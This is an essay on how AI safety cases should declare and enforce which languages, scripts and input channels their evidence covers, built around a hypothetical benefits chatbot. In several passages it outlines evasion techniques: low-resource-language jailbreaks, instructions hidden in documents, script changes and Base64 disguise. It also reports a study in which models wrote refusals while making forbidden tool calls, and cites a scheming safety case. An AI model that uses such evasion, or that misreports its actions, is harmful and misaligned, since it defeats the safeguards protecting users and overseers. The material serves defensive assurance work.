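# Declaring and enforcing language and modality scope in AI safety cases

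## What a safety case is and why its language and channel coverage matters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas and the railways followed after fatal accidents in the late 1980s, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017. The change reflected a different approach to regulation, in which the regulator sets goals and the operator, who knows the plant, has to show how it meets them.

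AI developers have borrowed the method. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). The method's record is mixed. Habli and colleagues favour it but concede that robust evidence of its effectiveness is lacking. They also recall that the review after the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft drew attention to how a safety case can become mere paperwork. This can happen when a safety case holds only under conditions that nobody wrote down or checked.

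### The four components

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough", often as a risk threshold. The arguments are claims that, if true, together imply that the system meets the objectives. The evidence supports those claims and can include test results, expert judgement and records of how the developer works. The scope is "the range of conditions under which the safety case holds".

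Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case for a general-purpose model shows how the parts fit together. The objective is that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause such harm. The evidence includes capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its faults). The scope is a model that anyone with a free online account can reach through a programming interface, and the developer must prepare a new case once the model's capabilities have grown past a stated margin. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that such a case would be sound.

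A scope, on their account, should do three things:

- describe the system and the intended deployment in detail;
- set out which later changes the case still covers and which call for an updated one;
- list any other restriction, such as an expiry date, an assumption that a safeguard resists jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), or a use that the case leaves out. Their example of an excluded use is medical diagnosis.

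A one-sentence footnote to the last item adds that the safety case may need to address how the developer will prevent out-of-scope use. For languages, most of the difficulty lies in preventing such use.

They also expect AI safety cases to be broad in scope, because developers release models for open-ended use and nobody can assess every risk scenario individually. As one response, they consider writing narrower cases for particular applications.

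### How a limit goes unstated

In a hypothetical example, a county agency (the deployer) puts a public-benefits chat assistant on its website, using a model supplied by an outside company (the provider). Residents ask it about food aid, rent support and letters from the agency. Before launch, the safety team checked its answers only to typed prompts in English and Spanish. But some residents write in Haitian Creole, and some start a sentence in Spanish and finish it in English, which is known as code-mixing. Others upload a photo of a letter or speak into the phone. The forms in which content reaches the system (typed text, images and speech) are its channels, or modalities.

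The agency's safety case claims that "the assistant refuses harmful requests", such as requests for help in claiming benefits under someone else's name. Nobody can test that claim directly, since it covers every harmful request anyone might send. So the team replaces it with a smaller claim, that the assistant refused the harmful requests in the test set. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, call this substitution. In their example, they replace the claim that a model is poor at finding software vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a set of vulnerability-finding tasks. The substitution is legitimate only if the tasks and test conditions are representative of the real world, and they attach that assumption to the argument as a separate "side-claim" so that a reviewer can challenge it.

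The limit enters unnoticed at this step. The side-claim may well be true for residents who type English or Spanish, but no one has checked whether it is true for the rest. Yet the top-level claim has no stated language limit, so a reader will naturally take it to cover every resident.

A little arithmetic, again with invented numbers, shows what the tests leave open. Suppose 90 per cent of harmful requests arrive as typed English or Spanish, and the assistant wrongly complies with 1 per cent of those. Let *f* be its unknown failure rate on the remaining tenth. The failure rate over all harmful requests is then

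0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × *f*

and since *f* could lie anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, the total could lie anywhere from 0.9 to 10.9 per cent. Further tests in English and Spanish would sharpen the 1 per cent and leave the ten-point spread exactly as wide as before. Nor is the 90–10 split a fact of nature. A person who wants to misuse the assistant can choose the language, and will presumably choose one that works.

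A similar problem arose in a real safety case, though it concerned kinds of risk rather than languages. Google DeepMind published a case arguing that a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly working against the people who oversee it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the top-level claim was very broad, although the developers appeared to intend it to cover only severe harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). The reviewers could not tell whether human misuse combined with scheming, or harm from simple mistakes, was in scope. They were specialists reading closely, and a county official with less time would be more likely to accept the broad claim as written.

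### The size of the gap

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, published *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* in July 2026. The brief reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the more than 7,000 languages spoken worldwide. Tests for the gravest risks, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons or advanced cyberattacks, are especially concentrated in English.

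Because the figure counts languages rather than speakers, it makes the gap look larger than it is for the typical user. Twenty well-chosen languages could cover a large part of a chatbot's traffic. But the agency cannot choose which languages the benefits assistant's users speak, and some of them speak Haitian Creole, which has no benchmark.

Missing tests matter more because safety training does not always carry over fully from one language to another. The Forum cites emerging evidence that safety can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with little training data and in mixed-language prompts. Its most concrete example is a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, in which government bodies from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages and tested models across five categories of harm. Safeguards against jailbreaks were consistently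 the weakest, especially in languages other than English. Automated graders also disagreed with human experts in several languages, most of all in Japanese and Telugu. A developer can therefore have test results for a language and still not know how the model behaves in it.

The brief summarises other people's work and gives no failure rates, so it supports the claim that safety can decline outside English but can't be used to estimate the decline in a particular language, such as Haitian Creole. The Forum also regards the cause as unsettled. The model itself may behave worse, the classifiers that a developer places around it may miss more, or both. The Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because the remedy depends on where the failure occurs.

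The Forum points out that safety coverage is also uneven across channels, and an attacker can split a request between them, with the reasoning in text and the trigger in an image. Non-English instructions hidden in a document that an AI agent reads can get past screening built around English. Gaps in language and channel coverage also compound, so the Forum wants multilingual tests to include images and audio. For example, a photographed letter in Haitian Creole is outside the benefits assistant's tests in both language and channel.

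No developer will test 7,000 languages in every channel, and the Forum proposes tiers of coverage. Some combinations of language and channel will therefore lack evidence, and the developer has to decide how to handle them.

### Declaring a scope and enforcing it

Declaring a scope means writing down the languages, varieties, scripts and channels for which the safety case is claimed to hold. Makers of automated vehicles do something comparable when they specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function. Enforcing a scope is a separate job, which means building the product so that it detects inputs from outside the scope and treats them differently. That requires a gate (a check that determines where an input goes) and a fallback, which is what happens to inputs the gate turns away. The benefits assistant, for example, might pass them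 to a caseworker who speaks the language.

Suppose the agency declares its language scope but does not enforce it. It rewrites its claim as "the assistant refuses harmful requests typed in English or Spanish". The claim now matches the tests, a reviewer can see what is missing, and the agency can decide whether to pay for tests in Haitian Creole. But a resident can still write in Haitian Creole and get an answer that no part of the safety case covers. The case would also be incomplete under Habli and colleagues' argument pattern, which requires the developer to show that the system stays sufficiently safe within its defined operating context and, as a separate goal, outside it. A declaration alone does not support the second goal.

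Now suppose the agency enforces a language limit without declaring it. An engineer installs a language filter, and messages in Haitian Creole go to a caseworker. If the filter works, residents are better protected than before. But the claim in the safety case is still as broad as it was, and a reviewer has no written list to check the filter against. Six months later, a colleague adds voice input, or switches the filter off because it keeps turning away Spanish speakers, with no written warning that the safety argument depended on it. That warning would naturally go in Buhl and colleagues' second item of scope, the list of changes that call for an updated case, but such a list presupposes a declared scope.

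*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes "envelope-constrained" claims. Such a claim holds that a system is safe while it operates within validated limits, and that when it detects it has left them, it moves to a safe state by halting, doing less, or handing over to a human. The paper adds that claims bounded by context need evidence that something enforces the boundary. A narrow scope therefore requires considerably more evidence. An agency that claims safety only for English and Spanish, and relies on a filter to keep other languages out, must also test the filter, including how often it lets Haitian Creole through.

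Scope limits are also easier to enforce for channels than for languages. The agency can close the image channel by removing the upload button, but it can't block Haitian Creole this way because users type it into the same text box as every other language.

### Whether published templates mention language or channel

The published work gives little sign that safety-case templates prompt developers to state which languages their safety cases cover. If templates did this, safety cases would rarely leave limits on language coverage unstated.

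Buhl and colleagues list conditions on access, time, safeguards and purpose under scope. They do not mention language or channel, although their open-ended third item leaves room for both. Goemans and colleagues come closer, because they define the "realistic setting" in which a test should take place. Their definition covers prompts, fine-tuning, added software, computing budget and internet access, and they describe threat actors by skill, money, time and tools. They do not mention the language an attacker writes in, so a developer could follow their template faithfully and test only in English without having to check whether English was representative.

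Two works from the older discipline of safety engineering put more weight on context. Habli and colleagues build the operating context into their argument. One of their examples measures how image classifiers degrade under haze, low contrast and blur, which are input conditions much as language is, but they do not extend this to the language of a prompt. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment and insist that safety management begins with scoping the system and its context. If the county agency had worked in that order, it would have asked who its residents are and how they write before anyone drafted a test prompt. However, Feakins and colleagues do not discuss language or channel as conditions either.

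Lee and colleagues are the exception, but only for channels. They reviewed 112 studies and derived a set of claim types, two of which involve modality. A "constrained" claim may state that a system is safe with text-only inputs from internal sources. A "modality-limited" claim states that the system cannot process images, audio or video at all. They do not list language as a boundary, and a text-only limit still allows text in any language, including Haitian Creole. Their review covered only papers written in English, so it could have missed a language condition in work published in other languages.

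The existing schemes could include a language condition without being changed. The county agency could list "typed English and Spanish" among Buhl and colleagues' other restrictions, or write it as one of Lee and colleagues' constrained claims, but it would have to think of doing so without being prompted.

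## Operating domains for vehicles, and where the comparison with language fails

Makers of automated vehicles face a version of the county agency's problem, because they can't test a car on every road in every kind of weather. Instead, they state the conditions they designed it for and build it to stop safely when those conditions end. Regulators have taken up the idea. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, built around a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on a related draft, says that the safety case must show enough validation for the system's intended scope and that the draft stresses defining the operating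 conditions. Vehicle engineering therefore already pairs a written scope with a mechanism that responds when the vehicle reaches the limits of that scope, and AI developers could try to do the same for language.

### How the vehicle scheme works

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018), which engineers cite as J3016, gives the usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD): the set of operating conditions under which a driving system, or one feature of it, "is specifically designed to function". These conditions can include weather, geography, time of day, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. One of the document's examples is a driverless vehicle that runs only within a particular military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour. SAE has since revised the document but kept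 the definition, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) repeats it almost word for word.

A definition this open needs a checklist of conditions, and ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, provides one. It sorts conditions into scenery (such as junctions and lanes), environmental conditions (such as wind, fog, and rain in millimetres per hour) and dynamic elements, chiefly other traffic. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, turned the checklist into a machine-readable template. The template has no default for which side of the road traffic drives on, so an engineer must choose left or right before the domain is complete. By contrast, the AI safety-case templates have no compulsory field for language.

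Skoglund and colleagues also distinguish two ways of drawing the boundary. A restrictive definition includes only what it lists, and a permissive one includes everything except what it lists. The choice matters for languages because a restrictive scope of English and Spanish automatically excludes Haitian Creole, while a permissive scope that excludes only languages in which the system is known to perform poorly would include thousands that nobody has examined.

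Once the domain is on paper, the maker still has to show that the vehicle respects it. Hawkins, in *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, asks for evidence of three things:

- the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions;
- it detects when those conditions no longer hold;
- it then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by reaching a minimal risk condition.

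What happens when a vehicle leaves its operating domain depends on its level of automation, which SAE International grades from 0 (none) to 5 (full). A level 3 system signals a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. A level 4 system must reach the minimal risk condition by itself. For example, a driverless car that develops a fault in a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. SAE International treats driving and this fallback as distinct functions, and notes that a system capable of one may not be capable of the other.

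A minimal risk condition is a state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The Commission's regulation defines it as a "stable and stopped state". SAE International allows anything from stopping in the current path to returning to the depot, depending on what has gone wrong. An essay from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that this flexibility makes the term circular, because every system can reach a minimal risk condition if the term means whatever state that system can reach. In the essay's example, a car loses its sensors when it hits a deer and stops in a live traffic lane because it can no longer detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear. That may be the best the car can do, but a better-equipped driving system in the same vehicle would have reached the shoulder. The essay therefore distinguishes the condition a system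 can reach from the condition one should expect of it, and bases that expectation on the vehicle and the road, regardless of the driving system's own limits.

The distinction applies to the benefits assistant too. Suppose it answers every message in an unfamiliar language with a fixed English sentence telling the resident to phone the office. That is a stable state, and perhaps the best this product can attain, but a resident who reads no English can't follow the instruction and is left like a passenger whose car has stopped in a traffic lane.

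### Khlaaf's operating domain for AI in general

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposed extending the ODD from vehicles to all AI systems. The paper was first published through the security firm Trail of Bits and reissued as a preprint in 2026. Khlaaf argues that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties but not where it will operate. A general-purpose model can't be assessed this way because it has too many possible applications, and so too many possible risks. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf wants AI assessors to work the same way, evaluating one intended use at a time.

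The proposed taxonomy has five categories:

- *application*, such as law, health or government;
- *users*, which takes in the people who label data, the people whose data the system uses and the people who oversee it;
- *vector*, the surfaces through which harm can enter or spread, including data, the model and its interfaces;
- *protected characteristics*, such as age, disability, religion and language;
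- *assets*, such as computing power, data and money.

For a given use, an assessor goes through the categories and their subdivisions, including those that don't look risky, and rates each hazard by its probability and severity. Khlaaf leaves estimating those probabilities to later research.

The taxonomy thus treats language as an attribute of a person. Khlaaf includes protected characteristics because the harms of AI fall disproportionately on protected groups, which is a good reason to ask whether Haitian Creole speakers get worse service from the benefits assistant. That question is separate from whether anyone tested the assistant's refusals in Haitian Creole. An English speaker who pastes in a machine-translated request belongs to no disadvantaged language group, but the request is still outside the tests. The taxonomy lists inputs and outputs elsewhere, under interfaces, but doesn't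 mention their language or form.

This is easy to repair. Khlaaf calls the five categories a baseline and encourages organisations to add their own, so the agency could enter the input language as a condition under "vector" and also keep language as a protected characteristic. A harder problem is whether language behaves enough like the other conditions for the rest of the vehicle scheme to work.

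### Where language differs from weather

A vehicle can check several limits of its domain without interpreting the road ahead. A clock shows whether it is still daytime, a satellite fix shows whether the vehicle is still on the base, and a rain sensor measures the rain. None of these instruments depends on the software that recognises pedestrians. The benefits assistant has no equivalent, because the evidence of a message's language is the same text that the model has to interpret. A browser's language setting gives some indication of which language the resident uses, but the next sentence may be in another.

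A model's internal handling of language can also be entangled with its safety behaviour. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) examined three open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters in eight languages. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate "features", to look for features that accompany harmful or harmless answers and features that mark the language of the prompt. In Llama and Qwen the two groups pointed in similar directions, most strongly in the late layers, where the safety signals also peaked. Altering the safety features changed how often the models gave harmful answers and could also change the language they answered in. In Gemma the two groups stayed largely apart, so the entanglement isn't inevitable. Results from three small models are weak evidence about the biggest commercial systems. Where the entanglement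 does occur, a safety case that limits the languages in scope relies on a safety mechanism that is entangled with language.

Vehicles can have this problem too. Hawkins points out that low, bright sun can impair a vehicle's cameras, so a condition that should trigger an exit can also be harder for the vehicle to detect. Still, vehicle engineers can often choose a limit that a separate instrument can check, such as a time or a place, whereas no separate instrument exists for a language limit on typed text.

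Timing also differs, because a car usually approaches the edge of its domain gradually, which is why a level 3 system can give several seconds' notice. A bilingual resident can cross the edge halfway through a sentence: "Recibí una carta about my food stamps, ¿qué hago?" Both languages are on the agency's list, but the tests used English prompts and Spanish prompts and no mixtures. Checking only the first message of a conversation is not enough either, since the fifth may be in another language. Text is easier to handle than traffic in one respect, because the assistant can hold a typed message until the check finishes, without the collision risk of stopping a car.

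The most damaging difference is that an attacker can choose the language of a request, whereas no one chooses the weather to make a vehicle fail. Skoglund and colleagues describe how vehicle engineers exclude improbable situations once the chance of a dangerous omission is low enough. That reasoning assumes each situation occurs at a roughly stable frequency, so that a rare failure adds little to the overall rate. Someone who picks the weakest language can exploit the highest failure rate instead of the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that harmful requests succeed 1 per cent of the time in one language, 5 per cent in another and 40 per cent in a third. If those languages make up 90, 9 and 1 per cent of traffic, the weighted average is 1.75 per cent, but an attacker who has found the third language succeeds 40 per cent of the time.

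If a gate wrongly lets through 5 per cent of messages in the third language, an attempt in that language succeeds only 2 per cent of the time, and the attacker has a better chance in the second language. This calculation assumes that the gate's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. It also covers only one attempt, but an attacker can reword a message until the gate lets it through.

Khlaaf offers a partial answer. Safety engineering concerns how a system might harm its surroundings and security engineering concerns how hostile surroundings might compromise the system, but a threat can count as one kind of hazard, so a security analysis can be part of a safety assessment. The Commission's regulation already covers reasonably foreseeable misuse by passengers and other road users. The scheme can therefore account for an adversary, but rarity can no longer be a reason to dismiss a condition.

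Vehicle faults are also often easier to notice than failures in an untested language. In one of SAE International's examples, a steering part called a tie rod breaks, and the person on standby feels the car pull to one side and takes over. In another, the glass falls out of a side mirror, which the person doesn't notice and isn't expected to. A failure in an untested language is like the missing mirror glass. The assistant may answer a question in Haitian Creole fluently, with no error message or drop in speed, whether or not it still refuses the requests it should. A caseworker who doesn't read the language could look at the transcript and see nothing wrong.

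Vehicles also fail silently, and the Commission's regulation counts a missed detection as a hazard even when no component has broken. But a car that misses an obstacle tends to cause a crash that someone investigates, whereas a harmful answer can be seen only by the person who asked for it.

Language boundaries are also matters of degree. Residents mix languages in any proportion, write regional varieties, and use English programme names in otherwise Spanish sentences. Engineers can set a numerical limit for rain because it has an agreed unit and more of it generally makes driving harder. Languages have no comparable scale. Haitian Creole takes much of its vocabulary from French, for example, but good results in French don't imply good results in Haitian Creole. In practice, the cut-off is often based on a language detector's confidence instead. Upadhyaya and Sikdar, for instance, labelled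 a line of text "unknown" when their detector's confidence fell below 0.5, because such lines were typically mixed, symbolic or ambiguous. That score measures how sure the detector is of its label and doesn't show how safely the model will behave.

### Smaller domains, and domains drawn from data

Two ideas from safety engineering partly address these difficulties. The first is to break a large domain into small ones. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) assume that nobody can yet give strong assurance for the AI itself, so they surround it with simpler guards that can override it. Because a single guard for all conditions tends to intervene too often and too crudely, they suggest several, each matched to a narrow set of circumstances called a micro-ODD. In traffic, the guard might use forward-looking radar and emergency braking, while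 on a highway it might reduce speed based on cameras that see further ahead. A detector recognises the current micro-ODD and selects the guard.

For the benefits assistant, this could mean one safety classifier tested on English and another tested on Spanish, with everything else going to a caseworker. Defining scope for each component also exposes gaps that a single list hides. If the agency later adds a speech transcriber tested only in English, spoken Spanish is out of scope even though typed Spanish is in scope, because a spoken request must pass through both the transcriber and the classifier.

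The detector is the weak point. Bloomfield and Rushby insist that it needs its own assurance, but they expect its task to be rather simple, perhaps simple enough to do without AI. That may well be true of telling a highway from a traffic jam, but telling languages apart is harder, especially in short or mixed messages, and the error rates of language detectors vary widely. A script check needs no machine learning and will catch Arabic or Chinese, but it can't distinguish Haitian Creole from English or Spanish, because all three use the Latin alphabet. The half-Spanish, half-English sentence raises a separate problem, since it matches two guards. The agency could run both and accept the more cautious verdict, though neither guard has test results for mixed-language text.

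The other idea is to derive the domain from data after the fact. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, argue that experts can't write a complete domain in advance for a complex system, because conditions interact in ways that are almost impossible to foresee. Their method treats each recorded operating condition as an anchor point. A new condition *x* gets a score from each anchor, close to 1 if it is near and close to 0 if it is far away, and the scores combine into an overall degree of membership:

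α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

The condition counts as inside the domain if α(*x*) reaches a threshold. The developer sets the threshold using held-out data and a stated limit on false exclusions, which corresponds to a limit on false rejections at the gate.

A toy version shows how this might handle mixed language. It describes each message by the share of its words that are Spanish, and places anchors at 0 and 1 for the agency's English and Spanish tests. With bell-shaped scores of width 0.2 and a threshold of 0.5, both chosen for illustration, a message with one Spanish word in ten scores about 0.88 and is inside the domain. A message that is half Spanish scores about 0.09 and is outside, although both of its languages are on the list. The method accounts for the degree of mixing, and the agency could use it to decide where to test next.

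However, the method's results depend on what is measured. Christensen and colleagues work with continuous numerical conditions and validated the method on synthetic data and an aviation case, not on text. Applying it to text would require numbers that describe a message as well as altitude and speed describe a flight. The share of Spanish words isn't enough once residents also write in Haitian Creole. Closeness to past data also isn't evidence of safety unless the system behaved safely in that data, so the agency would need to define the domain from tested uses rather than from logs of what residents typed.

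Christensen and colleagues also decline to use neural networks to detect out-of-domain conditions, arguing that a learned detector would need its own assurance and, in a safety-by-design setting, its own ODD. Most language detectors are learned from examples, so an agency that relies on one has to declare a second scope, covering the languages, language mixtures and message lengths on which the detector has been tested.

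### What carries over

Hawkins's three demands also apply to language, and they are the most useful part of the scheme. The agency has to show that the assistant is safe in typed English and Spanish, that the product recognises other inputs, and that it then handles them safely. The restrictive list and the compulsory field also carry over, and the field would have required the agency's safety team to name a language before completing the form. The Stanford essay's distinction gives the agency a standard for its fallback that isn't lowered to match what the software can do.

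Input channels fit the vehicle scheme better than languages do. The product can detect whether content arrived as typed text, an audio recording or an uploaded file without interpreting it, much as a vehicle can read the time from a clock. But detecting the channel does not establish what is in the content, since a photograph can contain text in any language.

The safety argument depends much more on the detector for language than it does for a vehicle. The detector's errors need to be measured on mixed and hostile messages as well as ordinary ones. Hawkins advises makers to restrict their defined conditions further if they can't show enough safety within them. On the road, that often makes the task easier, because a vehicle confined to one base in daylight encounters fewer unexpected situations. The agency can't stop residents from typing in other languages, so each language it removes from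 its list adds to the messages the detector has to recognise and reject.

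## Writing down which languages, scripts and channels the evidence covers

If the benefits assistant's scope is written as "English and Spanish", two engineers could disagree about whether it covers a Spanish voice message or a Spanish question with two English words in it. This could happen even though a restrictive list excludes everything it doesn't mention. A usable scope statement settles such cases in advance by giving a separate field to each property of the input or output that could change how well the safeguards work.

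### The fields

The language field should name the variety tested, because a language's name often covers more varieties than the test data. *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025) found that two collections of recorded speech, Common Voice and FLEURS, do not state which dialects their language labels cover. The Cape Verdean Creole recordings in FLEURS are all in the variety spoken on the southern islands. Its Fula recordings contain only the variety spoken in Senegal, although the Guinean variety has more speakers. A developer who tested a speech transcriber on the Creole recordings and wrote "Cape Verdean Creole" in the scope would be claiming to cover the northern islands' varieties without evidence.

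Script needs its own field because many languages use more than one. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and many people type Hindi in Latin letters (romanised Hindi). The Frontier Model Forum lists changing the script of a request among the known ways to attack a model. The request gets past filters that look for familiar patterns, but the model can still read it. Tests in Hindi's usual script therefore give little assurance about romanised Hindi. Spanish has a milder version of the problem, since people typing on a phone often leave out accents.

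The statement also needs a plain yes or no on code-mixing, which a list that reads "English, Spanish" leaves open.

Text encoding is easy to forget because it's usually invisible. A computer can store the letter "ñ" as one character or as an "n" followed by a separate tilde, and a filter that searches for one form can miss the other. People can also disguise text, for example in Base64, which rewrites any data as letters and digits. The scope should list the forms the tests included, and the product can convert harmless variants to a standard form before checking them.

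The input channels are the routes by which content arrives, such as typing, speech, images and files. Some content reaches the model without the user sending it. Suppose the benefits assistant searches the agency's leaflets before it answers, and some are in Haitian Creole, which is outside the scope. A resident's question in English passes the gate, but the search returns a Haitian Creole leaflet to the model. The language of retrieved documents and tool results therefore needs a field too. The agency can easily enforce this limit by removing leaflets in out-of-scope languages from the index.

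The reason to list output channels is that a model can refuse a request in its final written answer even though it has made the forbidden tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested for this in *Mind the GAP*. They gave six models simulated tools for fetching records in six fields, including law, finance and education, then asked for data that the models were not supposed to fetch, often with a jailbreak. Even when the instructions told the models to check that each request was authorised, a written refusal accompanied a forbidden call in 219 of about 4,500 runs, and at least once with every model. When the instructions encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 had made a forbidden call in 79 per cent of the runs where it refused in writing, compared with 7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

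These rates depend heavily on the set-up. In most of the six fields, any call to a sensitive tool counted as forbidden, so some of the 219 may be exploratory calls made before the model decided to refuse. Newer models have also replaced those tested. Whatever the exact rates, a test of the written answers alone would have counted all 219 runs as refusals. Cartagena and Teixeira did not vary the language, so their results don't show whether the gap is wider in Spanish than in English. If the agency later lets the assistant open residents' case files, its existing tests of written refusals will not cover that use.

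### Language tags

Software already has a standard notation for several of these fields. *Tags for Identifying Languages* (Phillips and Davis, 2009) describes BCP 47, a scheme that builds a tag from short parts joined by hyphens, in a fixed order: language, script, region, then any finer variant. Only the language is required. Its code has two or three letters, and most of the three-letter codes come from ISO 639-3, a catalogue meant to cover all languages. The name ISO 639-3 is still common, although BSI's *Code for individual languages and language groups* (2023), the British edition of the current standard, replaced the separately numbered parts. Script codes have four letters and come from a companion standard, ISO 15924. A region is a two-letter country code or a three-digit United Nations area code.

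| Tag | Meaning | Effect in a scope statement |
|---|---|---|
| `es-419` | Spanish for Latin America and the Caribbean | Leaves out the Spanish of Spain |
| `ht` | Haitian Creole | Software that uses the three-letter code `hat` needs a conversion |
| `sr-Latn` | Serbian in Latin script | Leaves out Serbian in Cyrillic |
| `hi-Latn` | Hindi in Latin script | Covers romanised Hindi only |
| `uz-Arab` | Uzbek in Arabic script | Can't describe speech, which takes plain `uz` |
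| `yue-HK` | Cantonese as used in Hong Kong | Narrower than `zh-HK`, which means any Chinese used there |
| `und-Latn` | Unknown language in Latin script | All that a check of the script can establish |

The scheme's designers meant it for labelling content. The tag `es` on a document leaves the variety of Spanish open, but in a scope statement it means that the safety case holds for every variety. Phillips and Davis advise using as precise a tag as possible but no more specific than is justified. For a scope, what is justified should depend on the test data. Their advice to leave out the script when nearly everyone uses the same one also suits labels better than scopes, which is a reason to keep script as a separate field.

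The danger is greatest with a macrolanguage, a code that groups several languages. The code `zh` covers Mandarin, Cantonese and others, and Phillips and Davis warn that two languages in one such group may differ more than French and Spanish do. Everyday names can also mislead. According to Unicode's guide *Picking the Right Language Identifier*, what most people call Punjabi in Pakistan has the code `lah`, for Lahnda. Under the scheme, a tag's meaning can become broader but never narrower. A scope statement should therefore carry a date, so that a later change in the code list doesn't widen the claim.

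Language tags work worst for mixed language. The code `mul` means only that content is in several languages, without naming them or showing whether they alternate by paragraph or by word. Davis (2017), in *Spanglish*, proposed an extension that would write Spanish with some English as `es-t-h0-en` and English with some Spanish as `en-t-h0-es`. These tags name both languages and show which is dominant, but a message with one English word in ten would get the same tag as a message with four in ten. Existing tags can also fail to distinguish mixed language from romanised spelling. Unicode's *Hindi [Latin] Delta*, a list of changes to its language data, renames a variant of `hi-Latn` from "Hindi (Latin)" to "Hinglish", a word for a blend of Hindi and English. A developer who reads `hi-Latn` in a provider's documents can't be sure whether the tests used romanised Hindi, a mix of Hindi and English,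 or both.

Fluency has no standard tag either. Text by a lifelong Spanish speaker and text by a beginner are both tagged `es`, although the Forum lists fluency among the things that attackers vary. Tags also cannot represent a dialect continuum, in which neighbouring varieties blend without a clear border. Phillips and Davis concede that "the notion of what constitutes a language is not precise", so several tags may suit the same text. They allow private additions after an `x`, so the agency could write `es-x-noaccent` for Spanish typed without accents. But the model's provider will not understand such a tag unless both sides have agreed on its meaning, so an ordinary sentence will often work better.

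A valid language tag can also be attached to text in the wrong language. *Quality at a Glance* (2021), an audit of multilingual text collections, found text labelled as an Albanian variety that was in fact Alemannic, a relative of German. In another collection, 48 of 417 subsets carried codes for sign languages but contained text mostly in English or Spanish. Counting these labels would have added dozens of languages to the coverage without adding any evidence. A speaker of each language should therefore read a sample of its test set before its tag goes into the scope.

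A little-used extension of the scheme can help describe the evidence by recording that content has been transformed from another language. In this extension, which is documented by the RFC Editor, the publisher of internet standards, `ja-t-it` means Japanese derived from Italian, so `es-t-en` would mark Spanish test prompts translated from English. Marking translated prompts matters because the Forum warns that translated tests can drift in meaning and miss harms that have no English equivalent. For example, fraud against the agency might rely on a document or custom that only Spanish-speaking residents know, which prompts translated from English would not cover.

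### Choosing which languages to test

Developers who can't test every language often sort languages by how much data exists for them. A 2020 taxonomy by Joshi and colleagues puts languages in resource classes from 0 to 5, based on the amount of plain text and of text that people have labelled for training. English and Spanish are in class 5. A low class is a reason to expect weaker safety, since the Forum reports that training carries over less well to languages with little data, but a high class isn't evidence of safety. The class also applies to the language as a whole, so Spanish stays in class 5 even when a resident speaks it into a phone in a noisy room or mixes it with English.

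The Forum suggests three tiers of coverage:

- full evaluation for a set of high-priority languages;
- basic evaluation for further languages;
- a minimum safety floor, together with research funding, for languages with little data.

The brief would base the top tier on data availability, the number of speakers, the presence of people likely to cause harm, and a spread of language families and scripts. It doesn't specify how many tests each tier requires or what the safety floor consists of, so two developers could follow it and produce very different evidence.

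Its most useful advice is that tests with jailbreaks and other attacks should cover more languages than ordinary tests do. Ordinary tests can keep to the languages residents use, since a mistake about rent support in any other language would harm no resident, but attackers can pick any language. The agency might therefore limit its ordinary tests to English and Spanish but try attacks in twenty languages, including some with no speakers in the county. Those attacks would show how often the gate lets each language through and how the model behaves when it does, but they wouldn't bring the twenty languages into scope.

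### The intersection rule

A language tested on one component of a product may be untested on another. The benefits assistant relies on the model, on a guard model that screens requests and answers, and on a fallback for messages it shouldn't handle. The safety case relies as well on graders, the people or software that decided whether each test answer was a failure. The scope of the whole can be no wider than the overlap of what the agency or its suppliers tested for each of these:

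system scope ⊆ model ∩ guard model ∩ graders ∩ fallback

Suppose the evidence looks like this:

| Component | Typed English | Typed Spanish | Typed French | Typed Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Guard model | Tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |
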